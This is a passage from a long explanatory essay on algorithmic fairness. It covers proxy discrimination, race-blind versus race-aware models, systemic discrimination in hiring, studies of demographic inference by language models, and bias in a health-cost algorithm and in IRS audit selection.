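| Mixture | 62.5% | 47.5% | 59.5% | 50.5% | 0.85 |

The correction removes the whole gap in the first case, none of it in the second, and half of it in the third. A manager who expected equal results would be disappointed in the second case, but deleting the district there would make the scores less accurate. Everyone would get a score of 55%, which is 15 points too low for people from X and 15 points too high for people from Y.

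The method has drawbacks, several of which Prince and Schwarcz acknowledge. The organisation must collect data on a trait that it is not allowed to use in decisions. It might learn that the trait is highly predictive and be tempted to discriminate deliberately. A court might object to using the trait even in training. The arithmetic is also much harder for a machine-learning model with thousands of interacting inputs than for a model with two.

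The estimate of $\gamma$ is also a problem to interpret, because it reflects any errors or bias in the records. If instructors had unfairly failed members of B, the correction would treat the unfairness as a real difference in completion. The estimate can itself suffer from omitted-variable bias. If members of A finish more often because they have savings to live on during the course, group is standing in for savings, and adding savings to the model would shrink $\gamma$.

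### A narrower definition of proxy discrimination

People often use "proxy discrimination" for any neutral input that correlates with a protected trait and harms the group that has it. Prince and Schwarcz want to reserve the term for cases where the harm to the group is part of what makes the input useful. Under their definition, the stand-in case and the mixture would count, but the case where district itself matters would be disparate impact and not proxy discrimination.

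Their example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry the variants, so it is a proxy for genetic information. Black applicants would also pay more on average. But if membership predicted claims just as well after the insurer controlled for race, then on this definition it would be merely correlated with race, while still being a proxy for genetic information.

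Prince and Schwarcz argue that AI will inevitably find proxies when a banned trait predicts the outcome in a way that no permitted data captures more directly. The trait may cause the outcome, as the gene for Huntington's disease does, and a model without the genetic test result could instead use visits to a support group's website. Or the trait may be correlated with something hard to measure, as sex is with careful driving among young people. But if sex predicts performance in some job only because height does, recording height removes the need for a proxy. Extra data can therefore reduce this last kind of proxy discrimination while also giving a model more proxies to use in the first two.

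"Inevitably" seems too strong for a small model. If the permitted inputs contain no information about the trait, the model cannot use them as proxies for it. The prediction is much more plausible for systems trained on shopping, location and browsing records.

### The case for and against group-blind models

A group-blind rule guarantees that two people with identical permitted inputs get the same decision. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this principle anti-classification, and it has real value. Starr (2023), in *Statistical Discrimination*, points out that many medical formulas include race explicitly and make it harder for Black patients to get care than for non-Black patients with the same symptoms. A race-blind formula would treat these patients the same if their other inputs matched.

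But the guarantee covers only pairs of people who look identical to the model. Groups can still fare differently, as the two districts show, so blindness is not enough to prevent unequal outcomes. According to *Race-Aware Algorithms*, researchers who disagree about most definitions of fairness agree on this. Discarding the group data also makes a disparity harder to detect.

Leaving race out of a model can itself cause errors. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, built two models of diabetes risk from survey data on 18,000 Americans. One used age and body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height), and the other added race and ethnicity. They assumed that screening is worthwhile for anyone with a risk above 1.5%. The race-blind model gives a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 a risk of 1.15%, so it recommends no screening, but Asian patients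 with that score actually have diabetes at a rate of nearly 2%. It gives a 40-year-old White patient with a BMI of 20.5 a risk of 1.9%, so it recommends screening, but the true figure for such patients is 1.3%. Under this model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test that was likely to benefit them, and about 9% of White patients would have one that wasn't worthwhile.

Leaving out race brings the screening rates for Asian and White patients closer together but makes the decisions worse. The model that uses race recommends screening for 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients. For the model without race, the rates are roughly 79% and 85%, after subtracting the missed tests for Asian patients and adding the needless ones for White patients. These figures come from re-analysing a data set with purpose-built models. They show what can happen when age and BMI are the only inputs,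 not how any particular clinic's software behaves, and more medical detail might reduce the error.

Removing group membership from the data can also widen a gap. In the earlier example, group B's average test score is half a standard deviation lower. Suppose the two groups are equally able and the difference comes entirely from coaching. A cut-off of 1 passes 16% of A and 7% of B. A model given each person's group would add half a point to B's scores and, with the same number of places, select 11% of each group. A model without group data cannot make this adjustment, even though the same score indicates more ability in group B than in group A.

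In *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues found that including race when predicting college applicants' performance could increase both equity and efficiency. According to Inside Higher Ed, they used a national study of students that began in 1988, and their algorithms tried to admit as many people as possible who would get high college grades. They recommend making the best prediction first, with race included, and then expressing any preference for equity, for example through different cut-offs. That may be sound statistics, but supporters of anti-classification reject different cut-offs by race.

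Removing race from the data can also make individual results less predictable. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) compared ranking models retrained on random resamples of the same applicants. Under any one policy, at most 9% of applicants consistently ranked in the top 20%, and removing race made outcomes more arbitrary for most applicants.

Adding the group to the data can also hurt the group that is behind. In the stand-in case, the blind rule accepts 64% of A and 46% of B. A training scheme that used everyone's group and approved people at their group's completion rate would widen the gap, accepting 80% of A and 30% of B. Leaving the group out hurts B when the permitted inputs understate how well its members will do, and helps B when they overstate it.

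### Whether every correlated input is suspect

Tschantz warns that removing everything that correlates with race, as well as race itself, invites "proxy fishing". An association can be measured in so many ways and in so many populations that an auditor could call almost any input a proxy. Removing all of these inputs would also discard information that is relevant in its own right. For example, a diabetes model could lose BMI merely because average BMI differs between groups.

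*Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests a compromise in which lawmakers gradually develop caps on an input's permissible "proxy power". The choice of measure matters, because a cap based on how well an input predicts the group would treat all three versions of the training scheme alike, since district identifies the group 80% of the time in each. A better measure would be how much the input's estimated effect shrinks when the group is added to the model. District's effect starts at 30 points in each version, then falls to 0 when district is only a stand-in, falls to 15 in the mixture, and stays at 30 when district itself matters.

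### What language models infer from ordinary text

Text given to a language model may have no race or sex column to delete, but its topic, phrasing and dialect can all carry information about the writer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes an audit by Wyss and Overdorf of software that matches social-media posts to their authors. When the testers removed the true author from the list of candidates, the software tended to pick someone from the same demographic group. This suggests that writing style carries group information, but it doesn't show that language models judge individuals well. In the paper's own small test, six leading models misjudged age on three texts whose authors' ages were on record.

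Some models will guess a writer's demographics even when the text gives no clues. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked them to infer who had written each one. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 nearly always named a sex, race and social class, while GPT-5 nearly always declined. The guesses were mostly male, White, well-off and urban. These are defaults rather than inferences from the text, because a model that answers "White" for everyone has learned nothing about any individual writer. The researchers asked for the guesses, so the results don't show how often models make them unprompted.

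Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, added a question about salary, benefits, health, law or politics to the end of thousands of real conversations between people and chatbots, then compared three models' answers. Where salary advice differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Salary advice in individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000. A larger model, Kimi K2.6, was also poor at guessing users' traits. It did better than always guessing the most common answer for only two of seven traits, sex and English proficiency.

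The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice much better than the user's group did. People who had been discussing luxury travel got higher salary suggestions than people who had been discussing a job search. Younger users discuss job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower figures on average. A model can produce that gap without estimating anyone's age. Topic accounts for only part of the group differences, since adding it to the analysis reduced the influence of users' traits by about 15%. The setting was also artificial, because the users had not asked the final questions themselves. Instructing the models to ignore the user's characteristics worked only for the political questions.

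## Economic and sociological research on where the differences between groups come from

Most of the information an automated system has about a person comes from someone else's earlier decision. A teacher gave the grade, a police officer made the arrest, and a previous employer offered the job listed on the résumé. If any of them favoured one group, a later rule that treats identical records identically will carry that advantage forward. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, developed a way to measure how much of a gap between groups arises this way. Economists had usually studied only whether a decision-maker treats two people with the same record differently because of their group.

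### Direct, systemic and total discrimination

Direct discrimination is treating people with the same record differently. Total discrimination is the whole gap between equally qualified members of two groups, and systemic discrimination is the part of that gap that comes from direct discrimination in other decisions.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job that all of them could do well. In each group, 40 of the 100 have used illegal drugs. Police patrol group B's neighbourhoods more heavily, so 30 of B's 40 drug users have a criminal record, compared with 10 of A's 40. The employer hires half of the applicants without a criminal record and a tenth of those with one, whatever their group. It therefore hires 46 people from A and 38 from B. The employer does not discriminate directly, and the whole gap of 8 percentage points is systemic.

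A less neutral employer might hire only 40% of B's applicants with clean records. The table shows the share of applicants each rule would select from each set of records.

| | A's records | B's records |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for A | 46% | 38% |
| Rule for B | 37% | 31% |

Write $H(r,g)$ for the share selected when the employer applies the rule for group $r$ to the records of group $g$. The decomposition is then

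$$\underbrace{H(A,A)-H(B,B)}_{\text{total: }15} = \underbrace{H(A,B)-H(B,B)}_{\text{direct: }7} + \underbrace{H(A,A)-H(A,B)}_{\text{systemic: }8}$$

Direct discrimination is what B's applicants lose because the employer uses a harsher rule for them, and systemic discrimination is what they would lose even under A's rule because of their records. The split depends on the order of the steps. Going through the bottom left of the table instead gives 9 points of direct discrimination and 6 of systemic. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2024), a draft of the published article, presents both versions and their average.

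An employer who knew about the policing could correct for it. If drug use matters for the job, a clean record is better evidence that someone hasn't used drugs if they are in B than if they are in A, because 10 of the 70 people with clean records in B have used drugs, compared with 30 of 90 in A. But this correction would be direct discrimination in B's favour, and a group-blind system can't make it, just as it couldn't correct for the coached test scores.

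People who could make this correction may not do so. For a December 2023 version of the paper, Bohren and colleagues asked hiring managers to rate résumés for entry-level jobs. Some résumés with Black names listed less work experience, to reflect an earlier study in which Black applicants advanced in hiring less often than equally qualified white applicants. The researchers told the managers about that study and how it had shaped the résumés. The managers still rated these résumés about 20% of a standard deviation lower than those with white names, and almost all of the gap came from experience rather than names. The lower ratings may not be a mistake, since a manager may think experience makes someone better at a job, whatever the reason an applicant lacks it.

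Hiding criminal records can backfire too. Conversable Economist's *How Economists and Sociologists See Racial Discrimination Differently* (2020) quotes a summary of research on US "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records early in hiring. Agan and Starr found that before the laws took effect, employers interviewed similar proportions of Black and white applicants without records, and that the laws then reduced callbacks for Black men relative to similar white men. Doleac and Hansen found that the laws cut employment among low-skilled young Black men by 3.4 percentage points. Employers who couldn't see a record probably used race to guess who had one. Software with no information about race could not do that, but it might make similar guesses from proxies for race.

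### What "equally qualified" means

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same decision because they hold different things fixed. Bohren and colleagues imagine three economists who study whether doctors recommend cancer screening equally to Black and white patients. In their example, a nurse writes down each patient's history, and the doctor reads the notes.

One economist gives doctors identical notes and finds slight discrimination against white patients, because the doctors partly correct for how nurses write. A second has patients tell nurses identical histories and finds slight discrimination against Black patients, because nurses describe white patients' histories in more serious terms. A third compares patients with the same true cancer status and finds a large gap that disadvantages Black patients, who less often know which relatives had cancer. All three could be right,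 because each treats patients as equal at a different point and leaves out whatever happened before it.

Earlier discrimination can change people's abilities as well as their records. Unequal policing makes equally suitable applicants look different, which Bohren and colleagues call informational systemic discrimination. Unequal schooling or training can create real differences in how well applicants do the job, which they call technological systemic discrimination. An employer could in principle remove a purely informational gap by measuring job performance better, but a technological gap would still show up in the better measurements.

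### Two hiring experiments

The published article reports two field experiments, and the 2024 draft gives their designs and numbers. In one experiment, the team sent car-industry employers fictitious applications under distinctively white or Black names. Some applicants had no work experience, and others had one earlier job in the same industry and area.

| Share who got a callback | White names | Black names | Gap (points) |
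|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 |
| One earlier job | 31% | 27% | 4 |

A conventional test with experienced applicants would find the gap of 4 points but miss the effect of the larger gap among beginners, which gives fewer Black applicants the chance to gain experience. To estimate that effect, the team counted vacancies in each area and surveyed 107 hiring managers, who expected to offer jobs to 55% of the inexperienced applicants they called back and 71% of the experienced ones. In an area with the median number of vacancies, eight, direct discrimination made up only about half of total discrimination. The systemic part is smaller where vacancies are very scarce, since hardly anyone gains experience, and where they are very plentiful, since nearly everyone does.

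The "about half" estimate is less certain than it sounds. If each applicant tries eight firms in each round and the firms decide independently, the callback and offer rates imply that 70% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants get a first job, and that 82% and 62% get a job in the second round. Of the 20-point gap in the second round, 9 points are systemic in one order of the decomposition and 4 in the other. The apparent narrowing of the racial gap with experience was also only marginally significant.

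These firms are also not typical. The team picked them because *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, by Kline, Rose and Walters, had found the widest racial gaps in the car industry. Despite its title, that study measured direct discrimination. Its 108 employers received more than 83,000 fictitious applications, and a distinctively Black name lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points overall.

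In the other experiment, the team had a language model write recommendation letters for men and women in science and engineering whose résumés were otherwise identical. The men's letters used phrases such as "independently spearheaded projects", while the women's used phrases such as "reliably developed and maintained software applications". 296 hiring managers each rated four candidates and suggested an hourly wage. There were three kinds of candidate: a man with a letter written for a man, a woman with the same letter except for the name and pronouns, and a woman with a letter written for a woman.

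When the letter was the same, a woman's name made no significant difference, and the suggested wages slightly favoured women. Giving a woman the woman's letter instead of the man's lowered her hiring rating by 26.6% of a standard deviation and her suggested wage by 42.7% of one. The total gap between a man with a man's letter and a woman with a woman's letter was 28.6% of a standard deviation for hiring and 31.4% for wages. Adjusting for standard counts of words about ability, leadership and independence barely reduced this gap, so the managers were responding to something those counts don't measure.

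This experiment shows that letters can carry a gap from one decision to another. A language model wrote these letters, so it is less clear how often human referees do the same. In *How Tinted Are Your Glasses*, Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025) examined real letters for academic economists and found that women got fewer letters about ability and more "grindstone" letters about hard work. The pattern is similar, but it doesn't show that the effect on hiring is as large.

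*Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) combined 37 US studies with 243,202 fictitious applications and found no significant gender gap in callbacks overall. The letters may help explain this result, because such studies give men and women the same supporting material, which real applicants may not have. An overall average can also hide direct discrimination in particular jobs. Park and Oh found that the direction of bias depended on the sex mix of the occupation, and that white women had an advantage in female-dominated jobs that Black women did not. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, a résumé audit that sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 job advertisements, found that white women, Black applicants and Hispanic men all got 28–43% fewer callbacks than white men for management jobs.

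### Segregation, networks and institutions

Sociologists had been making a similar case for decades, usually without mathematical models. Pager and Shepherd (2008), in *The Sociology of Discrimination*, reviewed evidence from employment, housing, credit and consumer markets, and considered organisations and social structures as causes alongside individual prejudice. Small and Pager (2020), in *Sociological Perspectives on Racial Discrimination*, argued directly to economists that institutions can discriminate through their rules, whether or not anyone now decides to discriminate.

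Hiring through referrals is one of their examples. In a town whose workers are split evenly between groups A and B, a firm might have a staff that is 80% A and 20% B because it once refused to hire members of B. If the firm now hires only people its employees recommend, and 90% of recommendations go to someone in the employee's own group, new hires will be 74% A. This happens even if nobody at the firm prefers either group and the firm picks among the recommended people by lottery. After the whole staff has turned over three times, it will still be 65% A.

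Layoffs can work in the same way. Conversable Economist quotes Small and Pager on research by Kalev, who studied 327 US workplaces that cut staff between 1971 and 2002. Managerial diversity fell further where the formal rule was to keep people by tenure or position, but not where it was to keep them by performance. The firms had chosen their own rules, so other differences between them may have contributed. "Last hired, first fired" also does not fully explain racial gaps in job loss. According to Equitable Growth's *New research reveals discriminatory disparities by race in U.S. job displacement*, there is too little evidence that Black workers lose jobs first because employers hired them more recently.

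Residential segregation connects many of these processes. In the 1930s a US federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, graded neighbourhoods from A to D for lending risk, using forms that recorded the share of Black residents. It marked D areas in red, which gave "redlining" its name. Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder found that D areas became more heavily Black than nearby C areas, and that the gap widened until about 1970 or 1980. Home ownership and house values were also lower in the D areas. They found the same pattern between C and B areas, although almost no Black people had lived in either before the maps, which makes it harder to argue that the maps merely recorded existing differences. A lender today that considers home equity but not race may still be relying on a measure that those grades affected.

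Where people live affects which schools they attend and whom they know. According to WorkRise's *Racial Inequality Labor Market and Employment Opportunities* (2020), racial groups remain separated into different jobs and industries because they differ in education and place of residence, referral networks are segregated, and employers still discriminate in hiring. In *The Race Discrimination System* (2012), the sociologist Reskin argued that disparities in housing, education, employment and other areas sustain one another, so researchers should study them as a single system.

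Sociologists use the term cumulative disadvantage for gaps that compound over several steps. Suppose success takes five steps, such as finishing school, getting a first job and obtaining a mortgage, and members of B are 10% less likely than members of A to get through each one. They are then 41% less likely to get through all five, because $0.9^5$ is 0.59. An audit of any single step would find only the 10% gap. This calculation treats the steps as separate, but Reskin argues that they interact. A setback in housing could make the next step in schooling harder, and the overall gap could then be larger than 41%.

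### How low expectations can confirm themselves

Two groups can also end up with different skills when they start with the same ability and face the same costs. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed how in a 1993 article, *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* Their model has four steps:

1. Each worker decides whether to pay for training. Some people find training costlier than others, but the spread of costs is the same in both groups.
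2. Employers cannot see who has trained. They see each worker's group and the result of an imperfect test.
3. Employers combine the test result with their expectations about the group, and give the good job to anyone who seems likely enough to have trained.
4. Workers foresee this, and train only if the better chance of getting the good job is worth the cost.

Expectations are stable when the share of a group that trains equals the share that employers expected, $\pi$:

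$$\pi = G\big(\omega\,[F_u(s) - F_q(s)]\big)$$

Here $s$ is the pass mark, which employers set higher when $\pi$ is low. $F_u(s)$ and $F_q(s)$ are the shares of untrained and trained workers who score below it, so the term in square brackets is how much training raises a worker's chance of getting the job. $\omega$ is the value of the job, and $G(x)$ is the share of workers whose training costs no more than $x$. The equation can have more than one solution, and groups can settle at different ones.

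For example, suppose the job is worth $10,000 to a worker and training costs are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. Trained workers pass the test 40% of the time and get an unclear result 60% of the time. Untrained workers fail 70% of the time and get an unclear result 30% of the time. Employers hire anyone who is at least 65% likely to have trained.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share that employers expect to have trained | 70% | 40% |
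| Chance that someone with an unclear result has trained | 82% | 57% |
| Do employers hire people with unclear results? | Yes | No |
| Chance of the job with training | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of the job without training | 30% | 0% |
| What training is worth to a worker | $7,000 | $4,000 |
| Share that trains | 70% | 40% |
| Share that gets the job | 79% | 16% |

Employers' expectations of both groups are accurate, and neither employers nor workers have a reason to change. The impact ratio is 0.20, although at first the groups differed only in what employers expected of them. Training records would now show a real difference in skill. This goes beyond statistical discrimination from noisy signals, which takes the groups' abilities as given.

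A group-blind employer would break the pattern, though sometimes with worse results. If the groups are the same size, 55% of all workers have trained, and a worker with an unclear result has a 71% chance of having trained. An employer that requires a 65% chance would hire everyone with an unclear result, and members of B would gain as much from training as members of A. If it required a 75% chance, it would reject everyone with an unclear result, and training in A would eventually fall to 40%. In both cases the groups would still differ at first, because people had made their training decisions under the old rule.

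Coate and Loury focused mainly on affirmative action. They showed that a hiring quota can give the disadvantaged group a reason to train and so end employers' low expectations of it. But a quota can also lead employers to be so lenient with the group that training hardly improves its members' chances, and the low expectations remain.

The model proves that this trap is possible. Some of the evidence that people respond in this way comes from laboratory experiments. In another experiment from the December 2023 version, Bohren and colleagues randomly assigned participants to two groups. Two companies paid each participant according to a noisy measure of effort, and one paid one group less for the same effort. People who expected to be underpaid put in less effort, so they also earned less from the company that treated everyone alike. In a field study that Bohren and colleagues cite, De Sousa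 and Niederle found that a rule requiring French chess teams to include women improved the performance of female players across the country. That fits the hopeful version of Coate and Loury's argument, though chess teams are very different from most labour markets.

### What an "explained" gap leaves out

In *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021) analysed data on more than a million Uber drivers in the United States. Men earned roughly 7% more than women, even though Uber's pay formula did not include a driver's sex. In an early draft, the researchers wrote that they knew exactly how drivers' work turned into pay and could explain the entire gap.

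Experience explained part of the difference. Drivers earn more as they learn which trips and places pay, and men learned more because they drove more hours a week. Men also worked in more profitable places and drove faster, which lets a driver finish more trips in an hour. The early draft also counted the time of work as a factor, but a later draft reported that differences in preferred hours did not contribute.

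This is strong evidence that Uber's formula didn't pay a woman less than a man for the same trip, but it doesn't explain why men and women drove in different places or for different numbers of hours. The later draft attributed the differences in place mostly to where drivers lived and, to a lesser extent, to safety. A woman who avoids a profitable area at night because she fears assault would count as having a preference about location, though the published abstract refers more carefully to "preferences and constraints". Someone who works fewer hours because of childcare would appear as a driver with less experience.

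Adjusting for such factors can hide the effects of earlier discrimination. In the policing example, an analyst who compared applicants with the same criminal record would find no gap between A and B. The analyst could truthfully report that criminal records explained the whole 8-point difference and that the employer treated like cases alike. But the adjustment would remove the effect of unequal policing. Economists call a factor like this a bad control because discrimination may already have affected it.

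Leaving the factor out is not neutral either, because it would count every difference in records as discrimination, even those that discrimination did not cause. Bohren and colleagues trace both approaches to a 1986 survey by Glen Cain. One adjusts for everything relevant to productivity. The other adjusts for nothing and attributes all the differences between workers to discrimination they faced before entering the labour market. Bohren and colleagues say it is still debated whether to treat a person's own choices as a cause in themselves or as a result of earlier treatment. In their terms, the Uber study left those choices outside the system it examined.

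The data can also leave people out. CORE Econ's *Persistent racial inequality in the United States* notes that US labour market surveys do not count prisoners, so official figures understate how many Black people are without work. Adjusting for the characteristics of the people surveyed cannot correct for the people left out.

### Causes other than discrimination

In *Discrimination and Disparities* (2018), the economist Thomas Sowell argues that researchers are wrong to expect equal results. He reasons that many achievements require several things at once, so small differences in each can produce a large difference in results. If 80% of one group and 70% of another meet each of five independent requirements, 33% of the first and 17% of the second meet all five. Groups differ in age, location, family circumstances and much else, so Sowell considers uneven outcomes normal. For example, he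 notes that first-born children are heavily over-represented among finalists for the US National Merit Scholarship. Siblings have the same parents and race and usually grow up in the same home, so racial discrimination cannot explain that gap.

This argument is a good objection to treating a disparity as proof of discrimination, but a much weaker explanation of any particular disparity. Small differences at each step also multiply in cumulative disadvantage, and the arithmetic doesn't show why 80% of one group and 70% of the other meet a requirement. The reason might be age or location, or it might be discrimination, such as a redlined neighbourhood or a biased referral network. The sibling example shows that large gaps can arise without discrimination, but not that racial gaps in hiring or lending do.

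Experiments that vary only the name on an application rule out age, schooling and culture as explanations for the callback gaps they find, so discrimination is at least one cause of disparities between groups. In *Race Discrimination*, Lang and Kahn-Lang Spitzer (2020) conclude that there is substantial evidence of discrimination but that "little is known" about how much it contributes to disparities. The evidence therefore supports Sowell's caution about the size of that contribution.

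Lang and Kahn-Lang Spitzer also argue that disparities and discrimination reinforce each other, which makes it less promising to look for a single percentage of the gap that discrimination explains. In the training example, one researcher could say that different rates of training explain why 79% of A and only 16% of B get the job, and another could say that employers' expectations explain the different rates of training. Both would be correct, and any division of the gap between skill and discrimination would be arbitrary because each affects the other.

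### Whether race can vary on its own

Measuring the effect of race seems to require comparing two people who differ in race and nothing else. Some philosophers and social scientists doubt that such a comparison makes sense. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that a cause must be something an experimenter could in principle change, which excludes race. The usual answer is that experimenters change what a decision-maker perceives, such as the name at the top of a résumé. But names can also suggest social class, and in the 2022 version of their paper Bohren and colleagues acknowledge that this particularly complicates studies of race.

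In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), Maya Sen and Omar Wasow propose treating race as a combination of elements, including skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and social status. Researchers can vary some of these elements, though not the whole bundle. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a law professor and sociologist, objects to this kind of approach in a 2019 article, arguing that race is a social category made up partly of the things researchers try to hold constant. A Black applicant and a white applicant with the same neighbourhood, school, speech and family wealth may not differ "only in race", because those facts are part of what being Black or white has meant in the United States. She thinks people need a moral account of why some treatment is wrong before they can decide which comparison would reveal it.

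A defender of the experiments can accept much of this. The callback rate for beginners in the car industry fell from 25.6% to 13.2% when the name changed, and the name caused that drop whatever race is. The dispute matters more when an auditor has to decide what to hold fixed. If a hiring model marks down applicants for their dialect, an auditor who compares people with the same dialect will find no gap, while one who treats dialect as part of race will find a large one.

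## Records from inside deployed systems: when the model predicts the wrong thing

People who test a system from outside usually see only its decisions. A few research teams have obtained fuller records, with the inputs, each person's score and at least some of what happened afterwards. These records let them check whether a model predicts its target equally well for every group and whether the target was a good choice. The best-known example comes from US health care.

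### A health-care score that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial score for finding patients with complex health needs. Hospitals offered these patients a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The study used records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured, between 2013 and 2015. The model took a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, and predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

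The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Black patients with the median score later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, while those in the top 5% cost $35,541 and $34,059. But the score did not predict illness equally well. At the cut-off for automatic referral, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

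Equal costs can hide unequal sickness if one group gets less care for the same illness. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending a year for White patients and $1,600 for Black patients. A model that predicts cost perfectly then gives a score of $8,000 to a White patient with four conditions and to a Black patient with five. A cut-off at $8,000 admits White patients with four conditions and turns away Black patients with four. If $k$ is a group's spending per condition, then at any given score

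$$\frac{\text{conditions}_B}{\text{conditions}_W} = \frac{k_W}{k_B}$$

which is 1.25 in this example. The hospital's figures of 4.8 and 3.8 give 1.26. Predicting cost more accurately would not help, because the mistake is to treat cost as a measure of need. The model also didn't need to know anyone's race to reproduce the lower spending on Black patients, since its inputs included the previous year's costs.

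In the hospital's records, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, or $1,144 less if they had the same specific conditions. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get to appointments or take time off work, and that some Black patients distrust doctors or receive worse treatment from them. The records can't show how much each of these contributes to the difference in cost.

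### What happened when the target changed

The team trained three models of their own on two-thirds of the data, each with a different target and none with race as an input. They then examined the patients with the top 3% of scores in the remaining third.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
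| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, but that group accounted for about a quarter less of total spending. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, avoidable cost is a better target than total cost even for a hospital that mainly wants to save money, because these programmes work mostly by preventing emergencies.

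The same study also reports a larger rise in the Black share, from 17.7% to 46.5%. To get this figure, the team replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. This method used illness recorded after the score, which no model would have when the decision was made. The 46.5% therefore shows the size of the disparity, while the 26.7% is a better guide to what a new model could achieve.

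Doctors' judgement did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Chance could easily produce that difference. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share of Black patients to 29.2%.

The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect target too. A condition is counted only once it is diagnosed, and Black patients had fewer outpatient visits, so the records may understate how ill they were. The count also doesn't measure how much a patient would gain from the programme. The hospital, like others, assumed that the sickest patients would gain the most.

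The researchers contacted the score's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together they then tried having the model predict a combination of health and cost, leaving the rest of it unchanged, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include improvements in a later version, but it is unclear whether the manufacturer ever did.

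The case has changed how researchers review medical models. A 2022 checklist, *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, includes a question about whether the model's target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity test, because cost is reliable and well measured.

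That argument applies well beyond health care. Write the recorded target as

$$y = w + t$$

where $w$ is what the model's users want to know and $t$ is the effect of how people have been treated. Given inputs $x$ and plenty of data, a model predicts

$$E[y \mid x] = E[w \mid x] + E[t \mid x]$$

In the hospital's case, $t$ was the reduction in spending that resulted from patients getting less care, so it was negative, and it was larger in size for Black patients. More data brings the predictions closer to $y$ but cannot separate $t$ from the rest of it. Checking the predictions against $y$ will not reveal the problem, because both include $t$. Checks against arrest records miss the effect of uneven policing for the same reason.

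### Tax audits selected without data on race

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not collect data on taxpayers' race, but it audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024). The estimate is based on about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. The version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* (Elzayn and colleagues, 2025) gave the same range.

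The range is wide because the team, like LinkedIn, had to estimate race from names and locations. They measured the gap in two ways. Suppose half of taxpayers each have an 80% probability of being Black and the other half each have a 20% probability, and the IRS audits 2% of Black taxpayers and 1% of others. The audit rate is then 1.8% in the first half and 1.2% in the second.

One method counts a person with an 80% probability as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one. It produces audit rates of 1.68% for Black taxpayers and 1.32% for non-Black taxpayers, which understates the gap because it partly mixes the groups. The other method draws a line through the two halves' audit rates and extends it to probabilities of 0% and 100%. It gets the gap right in this example, but overstates it if people with distinctively Black names or neighbourhoods face more audits for some other reason,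 such as low income. The team checked both methods against the self-reported race of about 2.5 million voters in North Carolina. As expected, the first method underestimated the gap and the second overestimated it, so the true gap probably lies between the two estimates.

Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that is larger for those with children, and the IRS audited claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers. This explains only part of the gap in audit rates, because even among claimants the IRS audited about 3% of Black taxpayers and 1% of others. In the team's main calculation, the difference among claimants accounts for 70–73% of the overall gap, though other reasonable methods put that share anywhere from 32% to 83%.

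The IRS selected most EITC returns for audit automatically, without using race, so Elzayn and colleagues are confident that disparate treatment did not cause the gap. Differences in how much tax people underreported could not explain all of it either, because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than non-Black claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

### Overclaimed credits or unpaid tax

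Ordinary audits reveal errors only in the returns the IRS chose to examine, so they cannot show what auditing other returns would have found. The IRS also audits some returns at random for research. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of these random audits, from 2010 to 2014, to simulate selecting 1.45% of EITC claimants using different prediction targets.

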